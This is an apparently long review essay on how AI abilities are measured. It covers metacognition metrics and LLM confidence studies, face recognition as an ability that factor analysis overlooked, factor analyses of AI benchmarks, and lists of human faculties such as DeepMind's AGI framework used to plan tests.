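The Brier score reflects both the calibration and the discrimination of a model's confidence. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.8. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score equals the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on accuracy.

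| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0.034 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.21 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.21 |

Model B is better calibrated than Model A. It always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, whereas Model A is always right when it states 0.9. But a user can easily correct for Model A's error by reading 0.9 as "certainly right" and 0.3 as "certainly wrong". Model B's confidence never changes, so it can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue that expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, can favour the wrong model.

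The Brier score is also flawed, because it mixes metacognition with knowledge. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.97 confidence scores 0.029, which is better than Model A's score, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Comparing models fairly requires a measure that accounts for how good each one is at the task.

Psychologists usually use the ratio meta-d′/d′. The lower part, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well somebody tells two things apart, such as sentences with a missing "the" and sentences without one. It is defined as

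d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who spots 84% of the altered sentences and wrongly flags 16% of the intact ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

This performance limits how good metacognition can be. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person answering at chance, whose right answers are all flukes, so no amount of self-knowledge could separate them from the wrong ones. Meta-d′ is calculated from the person's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal judge, who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the same ratings. If our sentence-checker has a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.4/2 = 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was not used in the confidence ratings.

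The ratio is a less pure measure than psychologists first hoped. Katyal and Fleming call it the gold standard, but they also cite studies in which it is inflated for people who use the high end of the confidence scale. It also requires a task with two possible answers, which rules out most of what people ask a language model.

### Do language models know what they know?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could judge what they knew. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in various multiple-choice tests. Kadavath's team also trained models to predict, without seeing any particular answer, whether they would know the answer to a question. This is close to Hart's second step, though Hart's participants had already tried and failed to answer. The models predicted fairly well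 on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

Later results depend heavily on how testers obtain the model's confidence. They can ask the model for a number or compute one from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, but these methods measure different things. When models put their confidence into words or numbers, they are mostly overconfident, and they use the scale crudely. According to Cacioli, Yuyang Dai found in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) that over 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers. If such ratings barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks self-knowledge or only expresses it badly.

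*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d′/d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. It used three simple tasks with two possible answers, as the measure requires: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. Each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. All the ratios were between 0.5 and the ideal of 1. GPT-5 was much better than the other two models at detecting the missing "the", with more than twice their d′, but its advantage in the ratio, which measures how well a model knows when it is right, was too small to settle whether it mattered in practice.

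The same researchers tested control as well as monitoring. When they told the models that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong, all three became less likely to give it, without being instructed to change their answers. This is still a rather basic form of control compared with abandoning a line of reasoning or looking something up.

Cacioli studied open questions, where meta-d′ doesn't apply, and measured instead how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct:

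information in confidence = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

Here *H* is the uncertainty about correctness before anyone looks at the confidence, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A value of 0 means confidence is useless for spotting errors. Cacioli took the confidence from word probabilities and ran four small open models through 224,000 trials. The table shows results for three of the models on trivia questions.

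| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Information in confidence | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 80.1% |

Gemma is the most accurate model overall, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it first. But if each model may decline the half of the questions it is least confident about, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more accurate on the rest. Anyone who chose by overall accuracy would pick the wrong model for work where hard cases can be passed to a person.

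The study also shows how fragile such results are. Earlier versions reported that confidence was less informative in more accurate models. Cacioli withdrew this claim after discovering that the automatic scorer often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, marking 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong. In the corrected data, the pattern weakened for trivia and disappeared on a second set of questions. The new scorer still makes mistakes, and the models are small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the exact ranking is tentative.

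Informative confidence also does not prove that a model introspects. Word probabilities partly reflect how fluent an answer is, and Cacioli does not claim that the models know that they know in any deep sense. The dispute between Hart and Koriat applies here too. A model could have something like direct access to its own state, or it could infer from the question that it probably can't answer correctly, as an outside observer might.

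Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by testing whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't get. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the relevant text. If a model has this privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The team found no evidence of this.

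Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got a more positive result later that year by changing the models' internal activity directly. While a model was processing an unrelated prompt, Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It couldn't have inferred the concept from the text, which never mentioned it. The detection was unreliable, but it is difficult to explain unless the model has some access to its internal states. The two studies tested different models on different kinds of self-knowledge, so their results don't contradict each other.

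In practice, most users need to know whether a model admits when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed on the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it didn't know |
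|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

An accuracy score would hide these large differences between leading models, but they may not reflect differences in metacognition. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% even if it couldn't tell what it knew, and another model might detect its own ignorance and guess anyway. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than an admission of ignorance. The rate measures behaviour, so the underlying skill could be better or worse than it suggests.

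### When a name covers too much, or too little

Even if psychology benefited from naming metacognition, psychologists have good reasons to be wary of AI evaluators naming as many new skills as possible. In 1904, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is treating two different things as the same because they share a label. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in 1927, which is treating one thing as two because it has two labels.

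Neither warning has slowed researchers in coining new names. Farid Anvari and colleagues searched the American Psychological Association's databases and found tens of thousands of constructs and measures, most of which researchers had hardly ever used again. Names are easy to coin, and the mind probably doesn't have tens of thousands of separate attributes.

Researchers on metacognition use several names for the same concept, and at least one of those names also has another meaning. Fleming and Lau list five other terms for metacognitive sensitivity, including "reliability". But people who work with the Brier score use "reliability" for its calibration component, which sensitivity is meant to exclude. In AI research, Servajean and Servajean found that another team had used a method very similar to meta-d′ under a different name. This difference in naming makes it harder for psychologists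 and AI researchers to find each other's work.

"Metacognition" may itself be a jingle, one name for several different abilities. Nelson and Narens distinguish judging in advance how hard something will be to learn, judging how well one has learned it, and the feeling of knowing something one can't recall. These judgements aren't highly correlated. Studies have also reached conflicting results on whether people have a general metacognitive ability across different tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* attributes the conflict partly to the measures, several of which don't control for performance. With such measures, someone who is good at two tasks can appear to have good metacognition on both, which can produce a correlation even if metacognitive ability on the two tasks is unrelated.

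Katyal and Fleming oppose defining metacognition as whatever its best measure, meta-d′/d′, captures, even though they helped to develop these methods. They worry that researchers will study the metric and lose sight of the construct. A measure based on confidence in single answers leaves out people's lasting beliefs about what they are good at, and their judgements about feelings, which can't be checked against a right answer.

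Going back to a loose definition wouldn't help either. Questionnaires can cover those broader beliefs, but people need the self-knowledge being measured to answer them accurately. On one questionnaire, people rate how their memory compares with a year ago. A person with an excellent memory and good insight will give a high rating, but so might a person with a poor memory who hasn't noticed.

Katyal and Fleming propose widening the construct one measurable piece at a time. For example, a researcher can record people's confidence in each answer and their overall opinion of their ability, then study how the first shapes the second. The same approach seems sensible for AI. Google DeepMind names metacognition as a gap in AI testing, and a comparison of benchmarks with a model's internal features found that the benchmarks neglect it. A single new "metacognition score" would be a poor way to fill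 the gap, because a model's stated confidence, word probabilities, willingness to decline a question and ability to notice a change in its own activity could vary independently. Evaluators should measure each before deciding that they belong under one name.

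## Face recognition: an ability that intelligence tests overlooked

Some people are much better than others at recognising faces. Psychologists were testing this ability in the late 1920s, but they took about eighty more years to establish that it has very little to do with intelligence. *Face recognition* (Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama, 2014) argues that psychologists had good evidence of this twice and discarded it both times because of how they usually build tests. If so, the same approach to building tests has probably hidden other abilities.

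The habit grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Spearman attributed this to a single general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Because this pattern is so strong, a test that doesn't correlate with the others looks like a bad test.

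### Two abandoned tests

In one of the six parts of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, people learned the names of twelve faces, then had to find those faces in a larger group and recall the names. Scores on this part correlated only 0.22 on average with scores on the other parts, and had little relation to general intelligence. Hunt, who reported these results, suggested that recognising faces was "relatively independent of pure 'brains'".

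Other psychologists saw the same figures as a defect, because they showed that the six parts didn't measure a single social ability and that the little they had in common was mostly general intelligence. Researchers soon stopped using the test. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske later made it their main example of an invalid test, in a paper that became the classic work on test validity. They advised measuring each trait in several different ways, which nobody had done for face recognition.

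In 1997 the Wechsler Memory Scale, a widely used clinical test, added a face recognition part. Critics treated its poor correlation with the rest of the scale as a fault, and the next edition left it out. Also in 1997, neuroscientists published major reports of a brain area that responds selectively to faces. Their colleagues were excited to learn that faces are a special case, though the poor correlation was also evidence of this.

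### What changed

Wilmer and colleagues credit the eventual discovery to three things. Some researchers brought from neuroscience the habit of looking for abilities that can vary independently of each other. Bradley Duchaine and Ken Nakayama wrote a much better test, the Cambridge Face Memory Test, designed to require as little general reasoning as possible. And researchers could test thousands of people cheaply over the internet, through a website where visitors take tests to learn about themselves.

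In the Cambridge test, people study some unfamiliar faces and then pick them out from among others. Scores had an average correlation with IQ of 0.01, after a correction for the narrow range of IQs in the samples. General memory ability doesn't explain the scores either. They had a correlation of only about 0.17 with memory for pairs of words, in a sample of 3,003 people, and about 0.26 with memory for abstract art, in a sample of 4,475. This means the scores shared 3% of their variation with memory for word pairs and 7% with memory for abstract art.

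A worthless test would also correlate with nothing, so the researchers needed to show that this one correlated with other tests of face recognition. It correlated at 0.60 with a test of ranking faces by how much they resemble another face on the screen, and at 0.52 with a test of naming celebrities. The first test hardly involves memory, and the second depends on faces people have learned over a lifetime. It would be hard to explain both correlations without an ability specific to faces.

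Later studies qualify this picture somewhat. *Face perception across the adult lifespan* reports a correlation of 0.42 between recognising faces and general intelligence, which seems to contradict the figure of 0.01. But its participants were between 18 and 88, and both abilities decline with age. The correlation with age was −0.46 for face recognition and −0.66 for intelligence. Holding age constant gives

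(0.42 − 0.46 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.46²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.17,

or about 3% of the variation. A review, *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, arrives at 3 or 4% from other studies. So 0.01 is probably a bit too low, but the main claim survives.

It is less clear how separate face recognition is from other kinds of recognition. Maratos, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring pattern recognition*, gave a small sample of 74 people tests with words, faces, cars and body parts, and found correlations across these categories. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* criticizes many studies in this area for testing only university students or measuring intelligence in under ten minutes.

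Face recognition easily meets one of the two conditions for a new kind of skill, because scores on other named skills barely predict who has it. It doesn't meet the other, because people already had the concept. Psychologists had a name and a test for the ability but were still wrong about how it related to other abilities.

### How factor analysis loses an ability

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of underlying factors. In the simplest version, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out for AI benchmarks,

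score = loading × factor + remainder.

The loading is how strongly a test score depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything else that affects the score. If scores are on a standard scale and two tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings. An analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations.

Here is an invented set of correlations, except that the 0.6 between the two face tests is the real figure.

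| | Vocabulary | Number series | Puzzles | Face memory | Face matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number series | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Face memory | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | **0.6** |
| Face matching | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 1 |

Suppose a test developer has only the first four tests.

1. Vocabulary, number series and puzzles all correlate at 0.5, so each has a loading of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 on a general factor.
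2. Face memory correlates with each of them at 0.1, so its loading is 0.1/0.71 ≈ 0.14. The general factor explains 0.14², or 2%, of the variation in face memory scores.
3. The other 98% goes into the remainder, together with lucky guesses and lapses of attention. The analysis can't separate the ability from the luck, because no other test shares the ability.
4. The developer checks how well each test correlates with the sum of the other three. The result is 0.52 for vocabulary and 0.12 for face memory, so face memory looks like the weak part and the developer removes it.

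Suppose the developer adds a face-matching test instead. If the two face tests shared only the general factor, they would correlate at 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02. They actually correlate at 0.6, so the analysis needs a second factor.

A common rule for deciding how many factors to keep leads to the same result. It keeps a component only if it accounts for more variation than a single test does. With four tests, the second component accounts for 0.97 times as much variation as a single test, so the rule discards it. With five tests, the figure is 1.48 and the rule keeps the component, even if the same people take the tests in both cases.

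A developer can get some warning of an unnamed skill by giving the same test twice. If the people who did well the first time do well again, the part of their scores that other tests don't explain can't be mostly luck. Wilmer and colleagues recommend revisiting "orphan tests", which gave consistent results but which psychologists abandoned because they correlated with nothing else. Those seem an easy place to start looking. A consistent test might still measure something trivial, such as familiarity with its format, so a follow-up test should work differently.

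### Recognising objects nobody has seen before

Psychologists have used the same approach to find a broader visual ability, which they call *o*. *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness* (Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) describes it as the ability to tell similar-looking objects apart, such as two species of bird. Birdwatchers would have an advantage on a test that used real birds, so researchers mostly use computer-generated objects, such as Greebles and Ziggerins, that participants have no experience with.

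An early test measured memory for novel objects. According to *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, scores for one type of novel object shared 23% of their variation with scores for a very different-looking type, but only 10% with recognition of faces or cars. The ability was also distinct from general intelligence. Later work found a perfect correlation between a factor from novel objects and one from familiar objects, such as birds and planes, after correcting for measurement error.

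*Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* gives an expected correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between two tests of *o* that use different objects and formats. But the average of the two scores correlates at about 0.8 with the factor derived from six tests. A developer who required high correlations between tests might have rejected both.

Smithson, Lin and Gauthier (2026) point out in *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* that *o*, a general ability to recognize objects, improves predictions of how well people do on visual tasks even when researchers already know those people's general intelligence. It also seems to be separate from face recognition. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* describes tests of 30 people with lifelong face blindness, 22 of whom were severely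 impaired with faces but had no such trouble with novel objects.

Smithson and colleagues then looked for a narrower ability by giving 204 people two tests of recognising prepared dishes. The scores remained correlated after the researchers controlled for *o* and for the ability to recognise outdoor scenes, which suggests an ability specific to food. But two tests of recognising pasta shapes would probably produce a pasta factor too, and calling that a separate ability would be the jangle fallacy, even with statistical support. It is sensible to require that a narrow ability also predict something outside the tests. Food recognition meets this requirement, since people who avoid unfamiliar food tend to be worse at it.

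### Aphantasia

Ordinary tests can also miss a large difference between people when they reach the same scores in different ways. In 1880, Francis Galton reported that when he asked people to picture their breakfast table, some saw nothing at all. Psychologists mostly ignored this until 2015, when Adam Zeman and colleagues named the condition aphantasia. More than 14,000 people then wrote to them, most saying they had always lacked mental images.

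Milton, Fulford and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, found that 24 people with aphantasia did as well as others on standard memory tests, but worse when describing events from their own lives or imagining a scene. Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend on the cut-off. Jin, Hsu and Li (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, cite a study in which 0.8% of people reported no imagery and 3.9% reported none or only vague imagery. They also warn that some people may misjudge their own imagery.

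### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

AI researchers now run factor analyses with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests, and they nearly always find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reported 79% for 96 recent models on 12 benchmarks, counting different reasoning settings as separate models.

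Some studies find signs of more than one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for almost 70% of the variation and up to two more that exceed chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component, of borderline significance, that goes with being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored highest on it.

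Benchmark labels don't match this structure well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks with the same label. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, which developers use to measure social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

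There are at least three reasons to expect a dominant factor whether or not language models have one general ability and little else.

First, models differ widely in size and age, and larger and newer ones tend to be better at everything. Kearns finds that the dominant factor in one large set of scores is mostly a stand-in for model size, a problem that doesn't arise with people. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the share of the benchmarks' common variation that the factor explained from 75% to 60%, although a drop of that size could be chance in such a small sample.

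Benchmarks also overlap in the skills they need. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap alone can make tests correlate, without any general ability. Suppose models had 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each benchmark drew on a random 70 of them. Any two benchmarks would then share about 49 skills and correlate at about 49/70 = 0.7. The median correlation between real benchmarks is 0.73, according to Epoch AI. With twelve such benchmarks, the first component would account for about

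(1 + 11 × 0.7) / 12 ≈ 73%

of the variation, which is close to the published figures. So those figures are compatible with one general ability, with 100 unrelated skills, or with anything in between.

Finally, evaluators tend to choose similar benchmarks. Zhu left the set's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. This was reasonable, but it had the same effect as removing the face test from the Wechsler scale.

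A single question that tests an overlooked skill can also be mistaken for a faulty one. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for faulty questions by assuming that a benchmark measures one ability, so success on any question should go with a high total score. They flag the questions that break this pattern and send them to experts. The method is useful, since up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed, for example because the answer key was wrong. But it would also flag a good question that needs an unrelated skill, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions can correlate negatively when they draw on different abilities. Experts who find nothing wrong with a flagged question should consider whether it tests a different ability, and perhaps write a few more like it. They should vary the format, because Desai and colleagues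 found that a shared format sometimes makes benchmarks agree more than a shared concept does.

Researchers who choose different benchmarks do find different factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a creativity factor that remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, and the analysis needed three. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. These are largely behaviours that companies adjust on purpose, though, so their independence is less surprising than it would be for skills.

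In an example from Krakauer, four older benchmarks produced nearly the same single factor no matter which models were in the sample. Adding a fifth, the science test GPQA, revealed a difference between the newer reasoning models and the rest. This result is tentative because only 19 models had scores on all five, but it is what we would expect from the face recognition example.

Factor analysis therefore can't find a skill that no benchmark requires, and usually treats one that only a single benchmark requires as noise. The method also depends on differences between models. If all of them have a skill, or none do, the skill produces no correlations, as with theory of mind in adults. A skill that only the newest model has would affect a single row of the data. Rating tasks by the abilities they demand avoids this dependence, but somebody has to list the abilities first.

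Finding only one factor doesn't rule out further skills within the benchmarks already in use. Zhu's main test supported only one factor. Yet when Zhu predicted models' scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors contained some real information, but they weren't strong enough to pass the main test, and their advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. Zhu says that a benchmark of something entirely new requires evidence from outside the existing set.

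Epoch AI proposes looking for such evidence by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what the models' training data contains, so it is hard to say what would be unusual for them.

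## Lists of human faculties used as plans for testing AI

Psychologists have been listing the abilities of the human mind for over a century, and AI researchers now use these lists, which were made for other purposes, to plan tests. Comparing benchmarks with such a list can show that few people are testing some human ability. It is less obvious how a list could help researchers notice abilities that people don't have.

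### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a plan for testing how close AI has come to matching all of people's mental abilities, which is roughly what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. The plan divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

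The team chose these ten faculties from research on the human mind, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. This research is a broader basis than factor analysis alone, which can miss an ability that only one test requires. But the evidence is about people, and the team presents the claim that these ten matter for AI as a hypothesis.

The plan has three stages.

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and each target a specific ability, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
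2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They should get the same instructions, examples and tools as the system.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats. The ten percentages make up its "cognitive profile".

A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each one. The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems, so it offers a plan for testing but no results yet.

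Burnell and colleagues compared the list with existing benchmarks and found many useful ones for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In the blog post that announced the framework, also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) added executive functions to the neglected faculties. Psychologists had also been slow to test two of these faculties in people, metacognition and social cognition, which includes theory of mind. All five faculties had names by 2026, though, so the list could only reveal that few people were testing them.

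The specific abilities listed under the ten headings may be more useful than the headings themselves. Under memory, for example, the framework lists prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a cue arises. An AI agent needs this if its user tells it at the start of a long job to delete a temporary password once the last test passes. Someone who thinks of memory as recalling facts might never test for this ability. The framework also counts forgetting as an ability, since a system has to discard outdated information.

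Even as a list of human abilities, the one by Burnell and colleagues has gaps. Its entries for visual perception include recognising objects but not faces, which people recognise with a largely separate ability. It also doesn't list creativity as a separate faculty, because Burnell and colleagues think creativity may be too hard to isolate and score objectively. They cover it indirectly through cognitive flexibility, knowledge and problem solving. That may not be enough, because AGC-Bench found a separate creativity factor in models.

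### The Kaggle competition and later results

Alongside the framework, Google launched a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests, offering $200,000 for new tests of the five neglected faculties. Entries closed after a month. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, the results came out on June 1, and GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes. The piece also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. This report of the accusation is second-hand, and an AI-written benchmark could still be good.

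*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a winner in the executive-functions track, gives a more useful account. The winner's entry, Turn Bench, consists of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then that it must finish what it had started, and kept building.

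Another set resembles a simplified Pokémon battle. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, but rechecked the worse ones and didn't commit to a plan until around turn 13. By then the game had reversed which creatures beat which, and the model didn't explore again. Five human testers found these battles trivial.

Those failures are informative, but five testers are far from a representative sample. The winner also admits that Turn Bench does not resemble real work or show stable results when the prompts change. Decades of research link people's performance on mental tests to their success at work, but little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues likewise say researchers still need to show what a weakness in each faculty would mean in practice.

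Getting people to write tests for a neglected faculty seems easier than establishing that the tests measure it. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes another benchmark hosted on Kaggle, which covers five aspects of how well calibrated models' confidence is. Oliveira cautions in the subtitle that the benchmark is "not a validated metacognition scale".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on a list of skills drawn from users' complaints. The team, which included three people who wrote the framework, collected widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models. They sorted the mistakes into five broad areas, such as visual perception and basic arithmetic, and expanded these into 500 trial prompts. Single prompts often mixed several skills, so the team regrouped them under 23 narrower skills. One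 question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires a correct answer on every repeated attempt and every close variant of the question. A person who can count mugs once can nearly always do it again, which may be why lists of human faculties don't include reliability. Starting from complaints therefore drew attention to a weakness that a list of faculties could easily miss. But the team kept only tasks that people find easy, so this method couldn't have found a skill that people lack.

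### Two other lists

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a different list in October 2025. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence based largely on factor analyses of several hundred sets of test scores. The list has ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

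GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their results show how a list of human faculties can reveal a weakness that most benchmarks don't test. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories, which few AI benchmarks tested. People take it for granted that someone they talked to yesterday will remember the conversation. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because a system that was perfect at everything else but could form no lasting memories would score 90% and still be hard to employ.

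A list based on factor analysis is likely to neglect abilities that all adults share. Hendrycks and colleagues included theory of mind, but as part of on-the-spot reasoning, where it counts for 2% of the total. Metacognition has no category of its own.

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the tasks.

1. The researchers defined 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and modelling other minds. For each scale they wrote a rubric that describes what a task at each level from 0 to 5 would demand.
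2. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.
3. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
4. To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, they trained a separate statistical predictor on the ratings of earlier questions and that model's successes and failures.

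ADeLe's predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be right 75% of the time for a model that answers 75% of questions correctly. In a fairer comparison, ADeLe beat other predictors, including language models that the researchers trained for the purpose, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. This suggests that its scales measure something general about what makes a question hard.

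The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. One benchmark, based on civil service exams, was meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also required specialised knowledge and metacognition.

| | DeepMind framework | 2025 AGI definition | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the list | Research on the human mind | Factor analyses of human test scores | Research on people, animals and AI |
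| Size of the list | 10 faculties | 10 abilities | 18 scales |
| Result for a system | Percentage of people it beats on each faculty | Points out of 100 | Level of demand it can handle on each scale |
| Theory of mind | Part of social cognition | 2 points, under reasoning | Part of a scale for social cognition |
| Metacognition | A faculty | No category | More than one scale |

Like the cognitive diagnostic model, ADeLe has no column for an unnamed skill, though its ratings are graded. But ADeLe predicts how a model will do on individual tasks, and wrong predictions can be evidence that a column is missing. Suppose two questions have identical ratings on all 18 scales, yet a model always passes one and always fails the other. GPT-4o may have misrated one of the questions, or the model may have seen the answer to one in its training data. If neither explanation holds, the questions probably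 differ in some demand that isn't on the list. A DeepMind profile can't provide this evidence because it doesn't predict how a system will do on any particular task.

### Abilities with no human baseline

Burnell and colleagues accept that a list of human faculties won't be enough. They think researchers are likely to find cognitive processes in AI systems that people don't have, and consider it certain that future systems will develop capabilities that don't fit neatly into the ten faculties. They mention two abilities that AI systems already have and people lack: perceiving the surroundings through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. They leave the question of how to identify such abilities for later versions of the framework.

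The framework does include one ability without a direct human equivalent, text perception. People take in text through another sense, usually sight, whereas a language model receives it directly as tokens. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. That is a reasonable minimum, but it measures the ability only up to the human level. A model might be able to compare every sentence of a long book with every other sentence, and a test based on this standard would show only that it had understood the book.

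Percentiles have the same weakness. Suppose a test measures how many random digits someone can recall after one reading, and the best person in the sample recalls 20. A system that recalls 500 and one that recalls 50,000 would get the same percentile, because both beat everyone. Evaluators can solve this by also reporting raw scores, but they have no scores to report for an ability that nobody thought to test because no person has it.

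### Anthropocentric bias

Judging AI systems by human standards is a bias only when there is no good reason to think those standards apply. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two kinds of this bias.

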